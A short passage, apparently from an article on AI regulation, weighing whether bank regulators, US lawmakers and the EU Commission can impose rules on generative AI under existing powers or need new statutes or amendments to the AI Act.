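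Bank regulators may need Congress less, because they could write a rule on generative AI under their existing powers over unsafe practices, though their recent guidance suggests little interest in writing one. A clinical licence would need a statute. Bergman wants the statute to override conflicting state rules, which he says an executive order alone cannot do. In the EU, a binding duty to announce new versions of a general-purpose model would require amending the AI Act or its annexes, but the Commission could seek a voluntary commitment sooner.
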